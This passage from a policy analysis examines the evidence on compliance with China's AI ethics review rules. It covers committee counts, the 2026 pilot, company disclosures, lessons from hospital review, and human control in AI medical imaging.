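| Expert reviews | A target for the pilot, but no results | Provincial departments and the pilot cities' final reports |
| Refusals and suspensions | None known | Annual reports and company disclosures |
| Penalties | None known | Provincial penalty notices and court judgments |

The national platform, whose user manual dates from November 2023, should make the first two totals easy to produce. MOST could publish counts by province and field without revealing anything about any particular company.

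The total number of committees on the platform would be of limited use, however. Nobody has published the number of organisations whose research is ethically sensitive enough to require a committee, so there is no figure to compare the total with. Hospitals could also account for most of the committees. If the platform held 6,000 committees and 5,700 belonged to hospitals and medical schools, only 300 would belong to AI companies, engineering universities and all other organisations. The number of committees that had met in the past year would be more informative.

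Duplicate registration systems could also distort the count. 周, 孙 and 周 pointed out in 2024 that hospitals already registered their research on a health ministry platform, and that some provinces and cities had platforms of their own. It was unclear whether a hospital and a company working together had to register a project on both national systems. A project might therefore be missing from MOST's platform because of confusion rather than concealment.

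Counts of expert reviews are just as hard to find. 周, 孙 and 周 reported that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu had begun to assemble experts and organise reviews, but did not say how many reviews had taken place. They also thought it unrealistic to rely on project leaders and their organisations to report listed projects, because some leaders deliberately avoid review and some organisations report late or not at all. A low count in a province could therefore mean that it has few listed projects or that many went unreported.

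The committees know which projects they have refused or suspended but have little reason to publish this information. None of the reports on the pilot mentions a refused or suspended project. A company might also withdraw an application after hearing that the committee was likely to reject it, in which case no refusal would be counted.

The Administrative Penalty Law requires departments to publish penalty decisions that have a certain social impact. But when a privately funded company skips expert review, the most likely response is an order to correct the violation. Such an order is not normally a penalty, so the public may never see it. The absence of penalty notices is therefore weak evidence that officials did nothing. Where research is publicly funded, the absence of published cases is somewhat stronger evidence, because the national science foundation publishes misconduct cases.

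### The pilot of June to November 2026

The pilot is the most likely source of compliance figures. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, MIIT's general office issued the notice on 9 May 2026 and gave provinces until 20 May to nominate one or two cities each and submit their plans. Provinces were eligible if they had a national AI zone, and these zones include Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Chengdu. Neither Xinhua's English report nor its Chinese one, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动* (2026), names the cities that the provinces chose.

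The notice set four tasks:

- **Local rules.** Provinces refine their review rules, and cities set up coordination between departments.
- **Institutions.** Organisations set up ethics committees, and cities explore building service centres for those without one.
- **Reviews.** Cities try out the procedure on real AI projects, provinces organise expert reviews, and both turn what works into technical standards.
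- **Risk network.** National, provincial and city authorities share information, report risks and issue early warnings.

Besides the database of risk cases, the planned products include more than five standards and technical tools for reviewers. Cities were to refer to existing guidelines on ethical risk assessment and generative AI, and to help develop standards for assessing risks and setting up committees. They were also to try out certification of organisations' systems for managing AI ethics. Certifying a truck manufacturer's management system could help a buyer choose between manufacturers, but it wouldn't show that a particular truck can stop.

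SESEC reports a target of at least three expert reviews, apparently for each province, with the lessons used to update the review list. Three reviews can reveal practical problems, such as a province that can't find a brake specialist, but they can't show how strict panels are. If a panel approved all three projects, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If ten provinces each reviewed three projects and approved them all, the upper limit would fall to about 10 per cent. Both limits assume that the pilot projects resemble other listed projects, which is doubtful if the cities picked cooperative companies.

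Incentives may also affect what the cities report. MIIT was to check progress monthly and evaluate each city's final report, and regions that did well could expect publicity and preferential policies and funding. City officials therefore have more reason to complete many reviews than to describe a panel that missed a dangerous fault or a local company that refused to cooperate. A useful final report would include the number of projects that committees sent back for revision and a description of what the developers changed.

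The notice also calls for a better mechanism for 通报 of review results. The term can mean circulating information within government or announcing it publicly, and Xinhua's English report uses "reporting", which could also mean either. If the results circulate only among officials, the pilot could improve supervision without giving outsiders any more evidence.

新京报 reported MIIT's August statement about reviews in several cities about halfway through the pilot. The ministry did not give the number of cities, projects or panels, but it said that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards. It also promised to monitor AI safety risks, maintain a database of security flaws in AI products and support research on aligning models with human values, so that people would use AI and control it. These plans could help with human control, but they don't show how many developers had tested whether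 anyone could stop their systems.

No results from the pilot were known by 5 December, but this means little because the pilot had ended on 30 November and the cities were to write their reports afterwards. If no results have appeared by the middle of 2027, their absence will be harder to explain.

### What companies disclose

Several Chinese technology companies had ethics committees before the 2026 AI Measures. SenseTime, best known for facial recognition, set one up in 2020. Alibaba announced a technology ethics committee in September 2022, with outside advisers and principles that included being "trustworthy and controllable". But a founding announcement can't show what a committee does later. Nor does a principle of controllability establish that a product has a stop function, or that the committee would halt a project without one.

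Soul, a social networking app popular with young people, announced an AI ethics and governance committee in June 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). The article describes AI on such platforms as a companion that takes part in users' conversations and influences their decisions. The announcement came three months after the AI Measures took effect, so the rules may have encouraged the company to act, though it could also have been responding to public concern about AI companions and young people.

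For an app like Soul, human control depends more on whether users can leave than on an emergency stop. Soul could disclose how many steps it takes to switch off an AI companion, whether the companion tries to persuade users to stay, and how often people who switch it off find it active again. An outsider could check the first two with an ordinary account.

Outsiders would learn much more from a company's review figures than from a page of principles. A company might report, to use invented figures, that it reviewed 140 projects, returned 12 for changes, refused 2 and suspended 1 after a failed stop test. Real figures would still need context, because a committee that refuses nothing may be too weak, or developers may have learned to fix problems before they apply. Descriptions of one or two changed designs would help outsiders judge which explanation is right, and a company could publish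 them without revealing its algorithms.

### What research on hospitals and universities adds

The Chinese literature on ethics review is much richer for medicine than for AI companies. *机构伦理视域下我国医院伦理审查研究的可视化分析* (黄, 黄 and colleagues, 2024) mapped 569 Chinese papers on ethics review in hospitals, published between January 2014 and mid-October 2024. The number of papers was rising, but researchers at different institutions and in different regions seldom worked together. Frequent topics included informed consent, clinical research and organ transplants, with more recent work on privacy and the efficiency of review. The study didn't measure whether committees do their job well.

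周, 孙 and 周 consider hospitals the most experienced organisations in ethics review, although some private hospitals, smaller hospitals and disease control centres conduct research without an ethics committee or without training its members. At universities, committees are concentrated in medical schools. Most small or secret research institutes have none. Few drug companies had set one up, although they employ many people with medical training, and they left most reviews to the hospitals that run their clinical trials. 周, 孙 and 周 describe ethics review and supervision at companies working in AI, big data and synthetic biology as almost non-existent.

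That strong claim needs care because it comes from a commentary that includes no count of companies and was written only a few months after the 2023 Measures took effect. The commentary cites a 2023 survey of research organisations in 11 provinces by 赵, 霍, 邓 and colleagues, which could serve as a baseline if someone repeated it now. A new survey should ask AI developers whether a committee has ever changed one of their designs, because asking only whether a committee exists would overstate compliance.

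Some of the medical experience should carry over to AI companies. 周, 孙 and 周 found that organisations care more about the speed of a review than its quality, and more about the first review than the follow-up. Companies have similar motives when a product launch is close. At a medical ethics conference in 2026, Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University said that committees' abilities varied widely and that they needed members, or at least independent advisers, who understood the technology. He added, in 张's *AI与伦理* (2026), that review alone was not enough because researchers had to carry out the approved plan in substance, not just in form. Review would also not be enough if a mine passed and then lengthened its one-second limit on lost radio contact.

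Other parts of the comparison with hospitals fit AI companies poorly. Hospital committees have had years of practice with studies that have known participants and a fixed plan, while a software company may change its product every week and never meet the people it affects. AI companies are therefore likely to comply less well than hospitals at first. But their engineers can automatically record every stop command and repeat a test thousands of times in simulation, which a hospital can't do with a patient's consent.

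In Yao (2026), *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, Wei Yiming, an expert on industry and information technology, says ethics governance requires technical support. The same article lists weak technical methods, incomplete standards and a shortage of professional tools as problems for AI companies. If the article is right, some companies may have a committee that wants to test controllability but doesn't know how.

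### Human control in medical imaging

Guidance for particular fields can make compliance easier to check. On 28 August 2026 MOST announced ethical guidelines for research on AI that analyses medical scans, written by the medical ethics sub-committee of the national Ethics Commission. According to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026), controllability is one of the guidelines' six principles. Hospitals may not use the AI's output as a final diagnosis, and doctors keep the final decision. Research participants may withdraw their authorisation at any time.

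The rule on final diagnoses gives a doctor the power to decide, as the first part of the human control clause does. Research participants' right to withdraw doesn't by itself let a patient or doctor suspend the software. The rule on final diagnoses is still far more specific than a general call for control, because an inspector can look for a doctor's decision in each patient's file.

A signature wouldn't prove that the doctor had examined the scan. A hospital could test this by adding 50 old scans that the AI is known to have misread to the doctors' normal workload, while ensuring that no test result reaches a patient. If the doctors correct 45 of the errors, they are probably exercising real judgement. If they correct only 10, the software is in effect making most of the diagnoses. The share of all AI results that doctors change would be weaker evidence, since a low share could mean either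 that the AI is usually right or that nobody is checking it.

### Why the public record is thin

Four explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true at once.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Weak enforcement | Listed systems in use without an expert review, and officials who knew but did nothing |
| Quiet correction | Correction orders in official files, or developers who describe changes that officials demanded |
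| The exemption | Many listed projects that skipped the panel because of a filing that covered ethics |
| A young system | Numbers of reviews that rise from 2027 as provinces finish their rules and find experts |

The explanation that the system is young is best supported for the 2026 AI Measures, which were less than nine months old in early December. Institutions are still forming. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 Measures, unveiled an academic ethics review committee only in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *中国社科院学术伦理审查委员会揭牌* (2026). The first national society for science and technology ethics held its founding meeting in Shanghai on 27 and 28 November 2026. According to 刘's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026), the scholar Jiang Xiaojuan said at the meeting that the field lacks action rather than consensus, and that principles are hard to put into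 practice without concrete measures.

*人工智能伦理风险与治理研究*, published in April 2025 by a research institute under MIIT, described the basic ideas and rules of China's AI ethics governance as initially formed, but listed practical problems and company requests that still needed a response. Newness is a weaker excuse for the 2023 Measures, which have covered AI since December 2023. Three years is long enough to publish a count of registered committees.

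Few chatbots reach an expert panel, possibly because services that already file with another regulator are exempt. The exemption doesn't cover committee reviews or projects such as the mine trucks, so it can't explain why figures for those are missing.

Quiet correction would fit the available sanctions, but it is the hardest explanation to disprove. Interviews with developers would help test it, particularly if people at different companies independently described the same kind of demand, such as a separate circuit for the stop button. The explanation would look much weaker if neither developers nor committee members could recall any change.

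Weak enforcement probably partly explains why some AI companies don't comply. 周, 孙 and 周 describe organisations that know they should set up a committee but deliberately avoid doing so, and a system that relies on them to report themselves will miss many projects. But their account dates from 2024, before the AI Measures and the pilot, and can't show how many companies still behave this way.

Driverless mine trucks would make a good test of compliance because they are large, visible and clearly on the review list, and some already work in Chinese mines. A researcher could list the companies that have developed new driving software for them since December 2023, then ask each company and province for the date of the expert review. If 18 out of 20 companies had a panel's opinion before their trials, the system works better than its public record suggests. If only 3 did, the researcher should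 ask the provinces what they did about the other 17. Correction orders would point to enforcement that wasn't publicized, while plans to start reviewing in 2027 would suggest that the system is still being set up. No answer would point to weak enforcement.
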